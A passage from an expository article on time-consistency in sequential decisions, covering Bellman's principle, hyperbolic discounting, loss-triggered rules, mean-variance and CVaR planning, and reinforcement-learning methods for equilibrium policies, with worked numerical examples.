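# Time-consistency in sequential decisions, and rules that make behaviour change after losses

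## When a plan stays optimal as time passes

A plan covering several decisions in a row is time-consistent if, at every later point the plan can lead to, the agent (the person, firm or computer program making the decisions) would still choose the rest of the plan by the standard it used at the start. Economists, control engineers and computer scientists study time-consistency because many ordinary ways of ranking plans can favour plans that lack it. Someone can work out the best plan on Monday, meet no surprises, and find on Thursday that a different plan is now best.

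Someone who acts differently after a loss may have changed their mind, but they may also be following their original plan or be bound by a rule that someone else imposed. Brokers close accounts that have fallen too far, investment firms take capital away from traders who lose, and many gamblers promise themselves that they will leave after a bad hour. An observer who sees only the behaviour often cannot tell which explanation is right.

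### Policies and Bellman's principle

Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, set out the mathematics of decisions made in stages. At each stage the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the action and chance together determine the next state. Bellman called a sequence of such decisions a policy, and called a policy optimal if it does best by "some preassigned criterion". Later writers defined "policy" more strictly. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) define it as a function that assigns an action to every possible history, meaning the full record of what the agent has done and seen so far. The stricter definition matters when studying losses because a gambler's policy must then specify what to do after losing the first ten bets, even if the gambler thinks that very unlikely.

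The agent ranks policies by a number called the criterion, such as expected total winnings or the probability of going home with any money. The policy that ranks highest at the start is time-consistent if, at every point the agent can reach by following it, the rest of the policy still ranks first, or ties for first, among the remaining options by the same criterion.

Bellman's principle of optimality is the claim that optimal policies behave in this way. Whatever the first state and the first decisions were, the decisions that remain must themselves form an optimal policy for the state in which the agent now stands. In its usual modern form the principle becomes one equation:

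V(s, t) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[ V(s′, t + 1) ] }

V(s, t) is the most that the agent can expect from state s at time t onward, r(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a, s′ is the next state, E is the average over chance, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that scales down rewards for each further step of delay. The term after the plus sign is the continuation value, the value of everything the agent can still expect. Bellman wrote problems this way because a series of decisions can allow too many sequences to compare one by one. Thirty yes-or-no decisions allow more than a billion. The equation lets the planner begin at the last stage and work backward, one decision at a time.

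Working backward finds the plan that is best from the start only if the principle of optimality holds for the criterion in use. It holds for expected total reward with exponential discounting, where a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. Suppose the best plan has a one in five chance of reaching a certain state three steps on, and a different continuation from that state would be worth 10 more to the agent on arrival. With γ at 0.9, switching to that continuation and changing nothing else would raise the plan's value at the start by 0.2 × 0.9³ × 10, or about 1.46, so the original plan could not have been the best.

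Two facts carry that argument. An expected value adds up the branches of the future separately, each weighted by its own probability, so a repair on one branch cannot spoil another. And exponential weights shrink everything after the third step by the same factor when the agent looks ahead from the start, so the two continuations keep their order. (The repair raises the value only if the branch has some chance of occurring, which is why the definition speaks of points that the plan can reach.)

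Cohen and Elliott (2018), in *Time consistency and moving horizons in risk measures*, proved a more general version. Their condition applies to two plans that are identical up to some date. If one is certain to look at least as good as the other when that date arrives, it must also look at least as good today. A criterion gives time-consistent optimal plans for every set of policies the agent may choose from if and only if it meets this condition.

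### How the property fails

Discounting was the first cause of time-inconsistency to be identified. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) concluded that someone free to reconsider a spending plan would generally not keep to it, even if all their expectations about the future came true. For example, a person in 1956 might divide some money between 1957 and 1958. If they give special weight to the present, then when 1957 arrives they will want to shift money into that year. Only a constant discount rate keeps the relative importance of the two years the same, which Strotz called the harmony case.

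Time-inconsistency comes from weights that depend on a reward's distance from today. Strotz gave the example of champagne on his birthday, September 26. If he values it more because it is his birthday, that extra weight stays the same as the date approaches, and his plans don't change. Lattimore and Hutter proved that discounting is time-consistent exactly when the weights an agent uses at any later time are its original weights, all multiplied by the same constant. An agent that values every reward equally up to a fixed date, and nothing after it, meets this condition even though its discounting isn't exponential.

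An agent that always looks a fixed distance ahead is not time-consistent, and sometimes does badly as a result. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent can cash in or wait. Cashing in pays 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next one prefers 2/3 next time to 1/2 now, so it waits. It then prefers 3/4 to 2/3 and waits again. It never cashes in, so it earns nothing. An exponential discounter with a discount factor γ of 0.9 waits twice, takes the 3/4, and never wants to change its plan. Lattimore and Hutter add that this problem seems rarely to be serious for game-playing programs with a fixed look-ahead, presumably because most strategic games don't have this pattern of payoffs.

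A criterion can also be time-inconsistent because it is not linear in probabilities, meaning that it does not just average outcomes by how likely they are. In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, Hu and Zhou (2024) give as examples variance and cumulative prospect theory, a model of human choice in which people distort probabilities. Suppose a person treats a 20% chance as if it were 26%, a 25% chance as 29%, and an 80% chance as 60%. They have a 25% chance of reaching a choice between 30 for certain and an 80% chance of 40. Planning ahead, they score a 25% chance of 30 at 8.7 and a 20% chance of 40 at 10.4, so they plan to gamble. If they reach the choice, they prefer the certain 30 because they now score the gamble at only 24. The same problem affects investors who subtract a penalty for variance, or who judge a portfolio by its conditional value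 at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in a specified worst fraction of cases.

A plan can also stop being optimal when a limit applies to it as a whole, such as a cap on the total probability that it ever fails, because the risk allowed on one branch then depends on the risk on the others. Sometimes preferences change unexpectedly. For example, a student who planned a legal career at eighteen may not want it at twenty-five. Strotz distinguished that case from his own examples, in which tastes don't change unexpectedly and the person departs from the plan only because the date that counts as "now" has moved.

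### Three agents and a delayed payment

Lattimore and Hutter note that many people would rather have 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days, yet thirty days later would rather have 100 today than 110 tomorrow. A simple discounting rule that counts today's money in full and all later money at 80%, however long the delay, reproduces this reversal. On day 0, both payments are in the future, so the 110 is worth 88 and the 100 is worth 80, and the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the 100 is available immediately and counts in full, while the 110 is still worth 88, so the person takes the 100.

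They have learned nothing in the meantime, and every payment is what they expected. An exponential discounter might prefer either sum but would prefer the same one on both days. At γ = 0.95 a day, the 110 is worth 104.5 on the day the 100 is due, so this discounter prefers the 110 whether that day is thirty days away or today.

Strotz described what happens to people in this position, and economists now sort them into three types: naive, pre-committed and sophisticated. Strotz wrote of precommitment, but the labels "naive" and "sophisticated" came later. He called someone who never notices the problem a "spendthrift". To see the differences more clearly in the example, suppose that on day 0, and only then, someone offers to buy out the whole claim for 84 in cash.

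A naive agent re-plans at every point without foreseeing that it will do so again. On day 0 it refuses the 84 because it expects to collect the 110, which is worth 88 to it then. On day 30 it takes the 100 instead, which was worth 80 to it on day 0, less than the 84 it refused.

A pre-committed agent binds itself to its first plan. Strotz listed two ways to do this, which are to make the choice irrevocable or to arrange a penalty for one's future self. Here, any penalty above 12, payable on day 30 for taking the smaller sum, is enough because it reduces the value of that sum from 100 to below 88, so the agent collects the 110 instead. Without the buy-out offer, being able to bind itself would be worth up to 8 to the agent on day 0, the difference between 88 and 80.

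A sophisticated agent cannot bind itself but correctly predicts its own behaviour. It knows that it will take the 100 on day 30, so the claim is worth 80 to it on day 0, and it accepts the 84. Strotz called choosing the best plan among those one will actually follow consistent planning. Hu and Zhou compute such plans backward from the last date, treating the agent's selves at different dates as players in a game. No later self wants to depart from the resulting plan, but it is not the plan the agent would have liked most on day 0, so consistency by foresight is weaker than the consistency that Bellman's principle describes.

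Naive behaviour can last a long time. Huang and Nguyen-Huu (2015), in *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience*, model a smoker for whom quitting gets about 65% harder with each year of delay. The smoker discounts hyperbolically, so difficulty one year away counts half and difficulty two years away counts a third. Quitting next year therefore always looks about 18% easier than quitting today, and each year the smoker puts it off again. Experience can help when the choice repeats. Hu and Zhou show that in a stopping problem with T periods, a naive agent becomes sophisticated after at most T − 1 rounds if it observes what it actually did and plans the next round on the assumption that it will do the same.

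Strotz wondered why people do not bind themselves more often. His explanation was that although people pay to limit their options, uncertainty also leads them to pay to keep options open. For example, someone who has irrevocably promised to hold an investment cannot sell it after learning that the company is a fraud.

### Stopping after losses without changing the plan

Because outcomes are uncertain, a change of course is poor evidence of time-inconsistency. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) call an agent time-inconsistent only if it takes the action it planned, sees a result for which it had already chosen a response, and then responds differently. A policy assigns an action to every history, so it can prescribe opposite actions after a win and after a loss, and an agent that does both is still following its original plan.

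Suppose a bettor places fixed stakes at even money and wants the highest expected winnings. The betting strategy is either good, winning 60% of the time, or bad, winning 40%, and the bettor is initially 70% confident that it is good. The chance of winning the first bet is 0.7 × 60% plus 0.3 × 40%, which is 54%. The chance of losing a bet is 60% if the strategy is bad and 40% if it is good, so each loss cuts the odds that the strategy is good by a third.

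| Straight losses so far | Probability that the strategy is good | Chance of winning the next bet | Expected gain per 100 staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 54% | +8.0 |
| 1 | 60.9% | 52.2% | +4.3 |
| 2 | 50.9% | 50.2% | +0.4 |
| 3 | 40.9% | 48.2% | −3.6 |

Assume too that the bettor sees how each bet turns out, whether or not any money is on it. This removes the one reason to make an unfavourable bet, which is to learn from it. The best policy is then to bet whenever the chance of winning is above 50%, and so to stop after three straight losses. The bettor can work this out before the first bet, so the original plan already includes stopping if the first three bets lose, which has a probability of about 11%. It also includes resuming if the strategy wins the fourth bet while the bettor sits out, because the chance of winning the next one then returns to 50.2%.

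The bettor accepted a bet an hour ago and now refuses one on the same terms because the chance of winning has changed. This may seem fickle to an onlooker, but a bettor who carries on after the third loss is the one abandoning the plan. To write the problem as a Bellman equation, the state must include the record of wins and losses, or the belief that the record supports. Adding a fact about the past to the description of the present in this way is called state augmentation. It allows a policy to respond to losses and still satisfy the principle of optimality at every step.

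### Rules that change behaviour after losses

If everyone already knows that the strategy wins 54% of the time, three losses in a row are just bad luck and give no reason to revise that estimate. The bettor's base objective, meaning what the bettor would maximise if nobody imposed any rules, is still expected winnings. By that objective, each further bet is worth 8 per 100 staked, the same as before the losses. Any change in the bettor's behaviour would therefore have to come from something other than evidence.

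Often that is a governance rule: a rule, set by someone other than the acting agent, that alters the agent's payoffs or permitted actions when a stated condition holds. Where the condition concerns losses it is a loss trigger. Three straight losses would be one, and so would a drawdown of 20%, a drawdown being the fall in value from the highest level reached so far. Such rules come in several strengths:

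- A penalty is a cost added to the objective that the agent can choose to pay, so a charge of 5 per 100 staked leaves our bettor still betting, and only a charge above 8 makes stopping the better choice.
- A stop-out ends the activity by force once losses reach the trigger, as when the owner of the money closes the account.
- A hard gate blocks certain actions from outside the agent and leaves others open, as when the bookmaker's system refuses new bets but still allows withdrawals.

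A planned response to losses, like that of the bettor who learns, is not time-inconsistent. The agent has one objective throughout, and the plan that was best at the start is still best after the third loss. The phrase "built-in time-inconsistency" could describe any arrangement under which an agent acts differently after losses, but it fits some of them much better than others.

When a rule overrides the base objective, whether the plan is time-consistent depends on whether the rule counts as part of the problem. Judged by expected winnings alone, a bettor with a strategy known to win 54% of the time who stops after three losses gives up 8 per 100 staked on every later bet, so stopping looks like a departure from the best plan. If the rule is part of the problem, "bet until the third loss" is the best policy available both at the start and at each later point. Cohen and Elliott treat commitments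 this way, as limits on the policies an agent may choose from. They acknowledge that an investor who may only buy once and hold is time-consistent by their definition because no other course is open, yet may be very unhappy with the investment later. Adding a rule also doesn't fix a criterion that was already inconsistent, so a naive discounter whose account has a stop-out keeps discounting naively until the account closes.

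The label fits best where the objective changes at the trigger. Suppose a bettor maximises expected winnings until the third straight loss, and from then on cares only about not losing any more. The bettor is still free to place a fourth bet, and the losses give no new information about the strategy. But the bettor refuses the bet, even though it was worth 8 per 100 by the earlier standard. This is the same kind of reversal as taking the 100 on day 30, and the same three responses are possible. The bettor may fail to foresee the change, commit in advance to the original plan, or plan around the change.

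A designer can sometimes remove the conflict by writing the switch into a single objective from the start. The state then includes the number of consecutive losses, and wins after the third loss add no reward. Expected total reward, defined this way, satisfies Bellman's equation. The agent that maximises it may also choose differently before the third loss, because with that loss it would now lose both the stake and all the winnings it could still have expected.

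## An investor who penalises variance or large losses

An investor can plan to take a risk after a loss, suffer that loss, learn nothing new from it, and then refuse the risk, even though no outside rule applies and the investor's attitude to risk hasn't changed. This can happen when the investor scores each plan by its average result minus a penalty for variance, the average squared distance of the results from their mean. Economists have judged portfolios this way since Harry Markowitz proposed it in 1952.

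### A bet worth planning but not worth taking

Suppose wealth starts at 0 and first moves up or down by 1 with equal chance. The investor sees the result and may then take a single bet, which pays 3 or costs 1, again with equal chance. The criterion is expected final wealth minus 0.3 times its variance. There are four possible policies:

| Policy | Final wealth (probability) | Mean | Variance | Score at the start |
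|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never bet | 1 (½), −1 (½) | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Bet only after a gain | 4 (¼), 0 (¼), −1 (½) | 0.5 | 4.25 | −0.775 |
| Always bet | 4, 2, 0, −2 (¼ each) | 1 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Bet only after a loss | 1 (½), 2 (¼), −2 (¼) | 0.5 | 2.25 | −0.175 |

The best plan is to bet only after a loss. After a loss, wealth is −1. Declining the bet keeps wealth at −1 for certain and scores −1. Betting takes wealth to 2 or −2, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4, and scores −1.2. The investor therefore declines, abandoning the plan at the only point where it called for a bet.

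The reason is that variance, seen from the start, has two parts: the spread of results within each branch and the gap between the two branches' averages. Betting after a loss raises the losing branch's average from −1 to 0, closer to the winning branch's +1. That cuts the second part of the variance from 1 to 0.25, a benefit of 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. Once the loss has happened, the winning branch is no longer possible and this benefit is gone. The bet then adds 1 to the mean and 4 to the variance, which lowers the score by 0.2. Seen from the start, that reduction counts for only 0.1 because the losing branch has a one in two chance, so the plan scores 0.225 − 0.1 = 0.125 higher than never betting. Bellman's principle needs each branch to contribute to the score separately, but under a variance penalty each branch's contribution depends on the results in the other.

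A certain payment lowers the mean and leaves the variance unchanged, so these scores can be read as sums of money. At the start, the investor would pay up to 0.125 for a way to commit. A penalty of more than 0.2 for declining after a loss would be enough, and the investor would never have to pay it. A sophisticated investor who cannot commit foresees declining after a loss and also after a gain, where betting scores 0.8 and declining scores 1, and so settles for a score of −0.3. A naive investor also ends up declining in both cases, but may first have paid 0.1 for access to a bet it will never take.

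A governance rule that forbids the bet after a loss removes the policy that is best by the criterion applied at the start, which lowers the best achievable value by 0.125. After the loss, an investor applying the same criterion no longer wants to bet. The rule therefore makes no difference to an investor who cannot commit in advance. Judged from the start, this investor would instead benefit from a rule that forces the bet after a loss.

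### Why the first plan buys more after a fall

The best policy in the table also minimises the expected squared distance between final wealth and a target of about 2.17. After a loss, declining the bet leaves wealth 3.17 below the target, a squared distance of 10.0. Betting leaves it either 0.17 or 4.17 below, and the squares average 8.7, so the investor bets. After a gain, the expected squared distance is 1.4 for declining and 4.0 for betting, so the investor declines. An expected squared distance is an ordinary expected value, so Bellman's principle holds for it, and an investor who keeps the target will also keep to the plan. The target equals the plan's expected result plus 1/(2λ), where λ is the weight on variance. Here those two terms are 0.5 and 1.67.

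Portfolios work the same way. Suppose an investor trades continuously between cash that earns nothing and a risky asset with average return μ and volatility σ, and wants the highest mean minus γ/2 times the variance of wealth at date T. The pre-committed policy then holds this amount of money in the risky asset:

u = (μ/σ²) · (K − x), with K = x₀ + exp(μ²T/σ²)/γ

Here x₀ is starting wealth, x is current wealth and K is the target. The holding is proportional to the gap between current wealth and the target, so every loss increases the holding.

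Basak and Chabakauri (2010), in *Dynamic mean-variance asset allocation*, used Strotz's consistent planning instead. Economists call the result an equilibrium policy because none of the investor's later selves gains by departing from it alone. With constant risk aversion γ and unchanging market conditions, the policy holds a fixed sum of money in the risky asset, whatever has happened to wealth:

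u = μ/(γσ²)

An investor who starts with 100 and invests for five years, with μ at 6%, σ at 20% and γ at 0.025, has a target K of 162.7. The table shows the holdings after one year at three levels of wealth. The third column is for a naive investor who reapplies the original criterion at that point.

| Wealth after one year | Pre-committed holding | Holding if re-planned | Equilibrium holding |
|---|---|---|---|
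| 80 | 124.1 | 86.0 | 60 |
| 100 | 94.1 | 86.0 | 60 |
| 120 | 64.1 | 86.0 | 60 |

After wealth falls to 80, the first plan requires the investor to borrow 44 to hold 124, while applying the criterion again at that point gives a holding of 86. After a rise to 120, the plan's holding is smaller than the one the criterion would then give. A drawdown limit would instead reduce the holding as wealth falls.

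Judged from the start, the time-consistent equilibrium policy scores 109.0, compared with 111.4 for the pre-committed policy and 100 for holding only cash, so it keeps about four fifths of the possible gain. Basak and Chabakauri note that the pre-committed investor has to follow the plan despite incentives to deviate. Cong and Oosterlee (2016) describe the objection that a real investor is on only one of many possible paths after the first step, and that someone with a settled attitude to risk may then have reason to leave the plan. The extra buying was attractive partly because of how it compared with gains on paths that are no longer possible.

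The equilibrium policy is also odd, because an investor with 80 holds the same 60 as one with 8 million. *Time Inconsistent Stochastic Control in Continuous Time* (Björk, Khapko and Murgoci, 2016) also studies investors whose risk aversion depends on their wealth. If γ is inversely proportional to current wealth, the equilibrium holding is proportional to wealth, so the investor sells after losses. An observer could easily mistake this for the effect of a loss rule.

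### A Bellman equation with a correction

In a 2014 paper on decisions at separate dates, Björk and Murgoci gave a general method for computing equilibrium policies, and the 2016 work with Khapko carried it over to continuous time. An ordinary Bellman equation passes one function back from the last date, the value of each state. The extended system also passes back functions that record what the later selves' choices will lead to. For a mean-variance investor one such function is enough. Let g(x, t) be the expected final wealth of someone who has wealth x at time t and follows the equilibrium policy from then on. Then:

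V(x, t) = max over a of { E[V(x′, t + 1)] − λ · Var[g(x′, t + 1)] }

g(x, t) = E[g(x′, t + 1)], using the action chosen in the first line

Today's variance of final wealth equals the variance expected to remain tomorrow plus the variance of tomorrow's forecast. The value V at t + 1 already includes the penalty for the remaining variance but not for the variance of the forecast, so the equation subtracts the variance term as a correction.

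In the two-step example, the investor's later self declines to bet in both branches, so V and g are both 1 after a gain and −1 after a loss. One step earlier, the average of V is 0 and the variance of g is 1, which gives a value of −0.3, the score of never betting. The pre-committed score of −0.175 does not appear in the calculation because the method excludes any bet that the later self would refuse.

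The correction is more complicated when the criterion depends on the date or wealth from which the investor is planning, as with hyperbolic discounting or wealth-dependent risk aversion. Each self then scores the same future by a different standard, and the system needs a separate function for every possible starting date and state. Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, point out that solving such a system numerically also requires full knowledge of how the environment behaves, which investors rarely have. Björk and colleagues proved that every problem of this kind has an equivalent time-consistent problem with the same solution, but writing down the equivalent problem requires already knowing the equilibrium.

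### Judging a plan by its worst outcomes

A variance penalty treats an unusually good result as harshly as an unusually bad one. CVaR depends only on outcomes in the worst share of cases, written α. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, use a definition that is also convenient for computation:

CVaR_α(X) = max over z of { z − E[max(z − X, 0)]/α }

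X is final wealth and z is a threshold. The formula takes the threshold and subtracts the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/α. The z that maximises the result separates the worst fraction α of outcomes from the rest. When α is 100%, CVaR is the mean, and as α shrinks towards zero, CVaR approaches the worst outcome. Banking regulations use CVaR as a standard measure of risk.

The static form of CVaR applies the formula once, to final wealth as seen from the start. It is time-inconsistent, as the same two-step bet shows. With α at 50%, never betting, always betting and betting only after a gain all score −1. Betting only after a loss scores −0.5, because the worst half of the outcomes then consists of the −2 and half of the cases that end at +1. After the loss, however, the worst half of the bet's outcomes is −2, while declining gives −1, so the investor drops the plan, as the mean-variance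 investor did. The plan scored better at the start because betting moved half of the losing branch out of the worst half of all outcomes. After the loss, the 50% applies to the losing branch alone, so the chance of ending at 2 no longer affects the score.

One remedy is to change the criterion so that it measures risk one step at a time. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, use nested risk measures, also called dynamic risk measures. For a series of costs Z these take the form:

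Risk at time t = Z_t + ρ_t( Z_{t+1} + ρ_{t+1}( Z_{t+2} + … ) )

Each ρ turns an uncertain cost at the next step into the certain cost the agent would accept in its place. The calculation works backward from the end, as Bellman's does. The result is time-consistent by a definition that Coache and Jaimungal take from a 2010 paper by Ruszczyński. If two plans have the same costs until tomorrow, and the first is certain to look at least as good as the second tomorrow, then the first must also look at least as good today.

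With 50% CVaR at each step of the example, the investor declines to bet after a loss, which gives a value of −1. The investor also declines after a gain, because declining gives 1 and the worst half of the bet would give 0. The worst half of those two values is −1, so the investor plans at the start never to bet and keeps to that plan later. However, nested CVaR is no longer the average of the worst half of final outcomes, so an investor who cares about final wealth may find it hard to interpret. Always betting scores −2 when nested and −1 when static, because taking the worst half twice leaves only the worst quarter of outcomes. Coache and Jaimungal built a learning algorithm for measures of this kind and tested it on a trading strategy, on hedging financial options and on steering a robot around obstacles.

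Another remedy keeps static CVaR but fixes the threshold z at the value that was best at the start. The investor then minimises the average amount by which the outcome falls below z, and this problem satisfies Bellman's principle. In the example, the best threshold is 1. After a loss, declining leaves a shortfall of 2, while betting leaves a shortfall of either 0 or 3, which averages 1.5, so the investor bets as planned. After a gain, declining leaves no shortfall, so the investor has no reason to bet. The plan that the CVaR investor dropped is therefore time-consistent if the threshold stays at 1.

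This second remedy usually requires state augmentation, which here means adding the agent's total reward so far to the state. The distance to the threshold depends on that total, and in many problems rewards arrive over several steps and the original state may not record their sum. The planner solves the augmented problem for each candidate threshold and then picks the best threshold.

### The shortcut that promises too much

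A running total of rewards can take any value, so tracking it takes a lot of computation. Many researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from rewards by trial and error, have therefore added the current risk level to the state instead, since it always lies between 0 and 1. The method comes from a 2015 paper by Chow and co-authors, and a series of later algorithms built on it. Hau and colleagues showed that it can fail to find the best CVaR policy however fine the grid of risk levels is, contrary to the claims of several papers.

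The method correctly treats a fixed policy's CVaR today as a weighted average of its CVaRs in the possible next states, using whichever permitted weights make that average lowest. A state with probability p and weight ζ gets a new risk level of αζ/p, which cannot exceed 1. The method goes wrong when it searches for the best policy, because it chooses the best action separately at each risk level and only then looks for the worst weights. The agent must choose an action first, and the worst weights depend on that action.

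The counterexample from Hau and colleagues has one decision. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and α is 50%. In state 2 it receives 10. In state 1 it chooses between a gamble that pays −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, and a certain payoff of 0.

With the safe action, the worst half of the outcomes is 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the gamble, the worst half consists of the −50 (probability 0.2) and part of the 10 (probability 0.3), which averages −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the risk-level method reports 4. It does so by putting a weight of 0.6 on state 1. At the resulting risk level of 0.6, both actions are worth 0 there, and 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 is 4. Putting more weight on state 1 would reveal the safe action's true value, but the method then switches to the gamble, which looks better at the higher risk level. With less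 weight on state 1, the gamble looks bad and the method switches back to the safe action. A single policy can't switch actions in this way as the weight changes.

The two-step bet has the same flaw. The risk-level method gives −0.33 there, although no policy does better than −0.5.

Hau and colleagues found that a similar method does work for value at risk, which is the cut-off for the worst fraction α of outcomes and ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. Their result also doesn't affect methods that keep track of the running total of rewards.

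Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the failure to a contradiction in the risk levels. They studied a version of the problem with three actions in state 1, where action 3 is the best choice, again with α at 50%. The method instead returns a policy that takes action 2 when the risk level in state 1 is 0.5 or lower and action 1 when it is higher. Computing the real CVaR of taking action 2 means putting all the weight on state 1, which raises the risk level there to 1. But at that level the policy would take action 1, so the method never evaluates action 2 under that weighting and reports a value that is too high.

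The reported value is provably never below the true CVaR, and the two are equal if and only if some set of worst-case weights can be reproduced without such a contradiction. Policies that ignore the risk level always meet this condition, so the method evaluates them accurately.

A better algorithm cannot solve the whole problem. The method was attractive largely because it promised one policy for every level of caution. In the same three-action problem, action 2 is best for a starting risk level of 25%, action 3 for 50% and action 1 for 75%. All three cases reach state 1 with a current risk level of exactly 0.5, so a policy based only on the state and the risk level must act the same way in all of them. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each risk level that matters.

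### Teaching a program the equilibrium policy

Some researchers instead accept that the criterion is inconsistent and train a program to find the equilibrium policy. The standard way to improve a policy is policy iteration, in which the program works out the value of its current policy, switches in each state to the action that would be best if it followed the old policy afterwards, and repeats. When the criterion is expected reward, each round produces a policy at least as good as the last from every state.

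With a time-inconsistent criterion that guarantee fails, because a change that raises the score at one point can lower the score at an earlier one. In the two-step bet, the policy of betting only after a loss scores −0.175 at the start. After a loss, declining to bet raises the score at that point from −1.2 to −1, so policy iteration makes the switch. The new policy is never to bet, and the score at the start falls to −0.3.

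Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, dealt with this by updating the policy backward from the last date. They measured progress by an ordering that puts later dates first, so a better choice at the end counts as progress even if it makes the policy look worse when judged from the first date. With this ordering, they proved that the algorithm stops at an equilibrium for finite problems.

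Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly concerned continuous time, where the problem can't be solved backwards one date at a time. In *A non-zero-sum game with reinforcement learning under mean-variance framework*, Guo, Han and colleagues (2025) studied two competing investors who each care about their own wealth and the gap between it and the other's. Their policy iteration converges to an equilibrium, even though individual rounds may not improve either investor's policy. Dai and co-authors had earlier proved convergence for a single investor, but only from a starting policy already close to the equilibrium. The stronger result depends on a specific model of returns in which the equilibrium has an explicit formula.

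Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency*, proved convergence for a much wider class of problems. Their agents choose actions at random and receive a small bonus for randomness (entropy regularisation), which keeps a learning program exploring. The proof shows that the change from one round to the next shrinks exponentially, so the sequence converges, and then that its limit is an equilibrium. The usual proofs show that values rise every round towards a known best value, but here values needn't rise, and nobody knows in advance whether an equilibrium value exists.

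The theorem covers only problems in which actions change the system's average direction but not the size of its random shocks. Buying more of a risky asset changes both, so the theorem does not cover the ordinary mean-variance portfolio problem.

The bonus for randomness also helps with the more basic problem that an equilibrium may not exist. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) cites an earlier proof that some problems with finitely many states have no equilibrium in which the agent always picks a definite action. Allowing random choices can create one. *Equilibrium under Time-Inconsistency* (2026) builds a general theory of equilibrium existence by adding the same bonus and gradually reducing it to zero.

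Guo, Huang and Yu avoid the bonus because it changes the problem, and in portfolio problems a small bonus may not guarantee a small error. Their algorithm alternates between two stages. In the first, it fixes its current estimates of the extra functions in the extended Bellman system, which leaves an ordinary time-consistent problem, and learns a policy for that problem. In the second, it revises the estimates to match what the new policy would produce. It repeats both stages until the policy and the estimates agree. The algorithm learns from observed outcomes and doesn't need a model of the market.

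For the mean-variance portfolio, the learned policy closely matched the known solution after 10,000 training episodes. This was a favourable test because the researchers had built the exact mathematical form of the solution into the program, which only had to find the parameters. In a second test, where a portfolio had to track a benchmark, the learned policy varied noticeably more between training runs under non-exponential discounting than under exponential.

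### The case for keeping the first plan

All of these algorithms look for a policy that the agent will not want to abandon later. Dang and Chen (2026), in *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization*, argue that such a policy can give worse results for someone saving for a pension than the supposedly inconsistent plan. They consider savers who balance average final wealth against its CVaR and who can neither borrow nor sell assets they don't own.

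To be time-consistent, such a saver must choose a new threshold at every rebalancing date, based on current wealth. If someone invests a single lump sum and it falls by half, the best threshold also falls by half, and the saver faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Earlier studies had found that the resulting strategy does not depend on wealth in this case, and does little or no better than keeping a constant share in stocks. A saver who needs a certain sum to retire on would find it strange to lower that sum after every bad year.

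The pre-committed plan keeps its threshold fixed. Dang and Chen show that it is also the best plan for a saver whose goal from the start is to limit shortfalls below that threshold, and this goal is time-consistent. They conclude that the saver has no reason to depart from the plan, so the common objection that nobody could be expected to follow a pre-committed policy does not apply.

They also argue that the choice of risk measure matters as much as the demand for consistency. A saver using CVaR chooses a share of the worst cases, such as 5%, and calculates the average outcome across them. With their alternative, buffered probability of exceedance, the saver chooses a disaster level, such as 100,000 dollars, and calculates what share of the worst cases averages exactly that amount. Pre-committed plans based on the two measures correspond one to one, but the time-consistent plans differ because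 the fixed disaster level limits how far the threshold can move when wealth changes.

In simulations with a market model fitted to 88 years of American data, Dang and Chen compared time-consistent plans that had the same average final wealth. The plan based on the disaster level had a better CVaR and better results at the 5th and 95th percentiles, but its median was noticeably lower, so a typical saver would have ended up with less.

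Lesmana and Pun, by contrast, prefer that a program acting on someone's behalf keep its plan open to re-evaluation. They argue that over a long horizon, events can depart from what the investor expected, and the original plan may no longer suit them. Their argument is strongest when the investor's beliefs about the market may be wrong, a possibility that the models behind pre-committed plans usually leave out.

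When those beliefs are right, the answer depends on whether the investor has a reason for the target beyond the calculation that produced it. A saver who needs 100,000 dollars to retire still needs it after a crash, and can reasonably take the risks that the first plan prescribes. The target of 162.7 in the portfolio example, by contrast, came from starting with 100 and having five years to invest. The same investor starting afresh a year later with 80 would calculate a target of 137.3. Unless the investor has another reason to keep the old target, sticking to it requires a commitment that the criterion no longer supports.

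## A failure limit that the plan breaks halfway through

Suppose the owner of a survey drone wants the most valuable data possible from each flight, as long as the chance of losing the drone is no more than 5%. One flight in ten runs into a storm.

| Weather | Action | Chance of losing the drone | Average value of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm (90%) | Fly high | 0% | 100 |
| Calm (90%) | Fly low | 10% | 110 |
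| Storm (10%) | Fly on | 50% | 100 |
| Storm (10%) | Turn back | 20% | 60 |

The best plan within the limit is to fly high in calm weather and fly on in a storm. It loses the drone on 0.1 × 50% = 5% of flights, which is exactly the limit, and the data is worth 100 on average.

Now suppose the drone is in a storm and a supervisor applies the same 5% limit to what happens next. Flying on has a 50% chance of losing the drone and turning back has a 20% chance, so the supervisor must reject both, which leaves no permitted action. The owner knew about storms from the start and still has the same aims. But the 5% limit originally applied to the average over all flights, so calm flights with no risk made room for a large risk in storms. When the supervisor applies the limit during a storm, the average no longer includes the calm flights.

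Problems of this kind are called constrained Markov decision processes. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, give the standard form:

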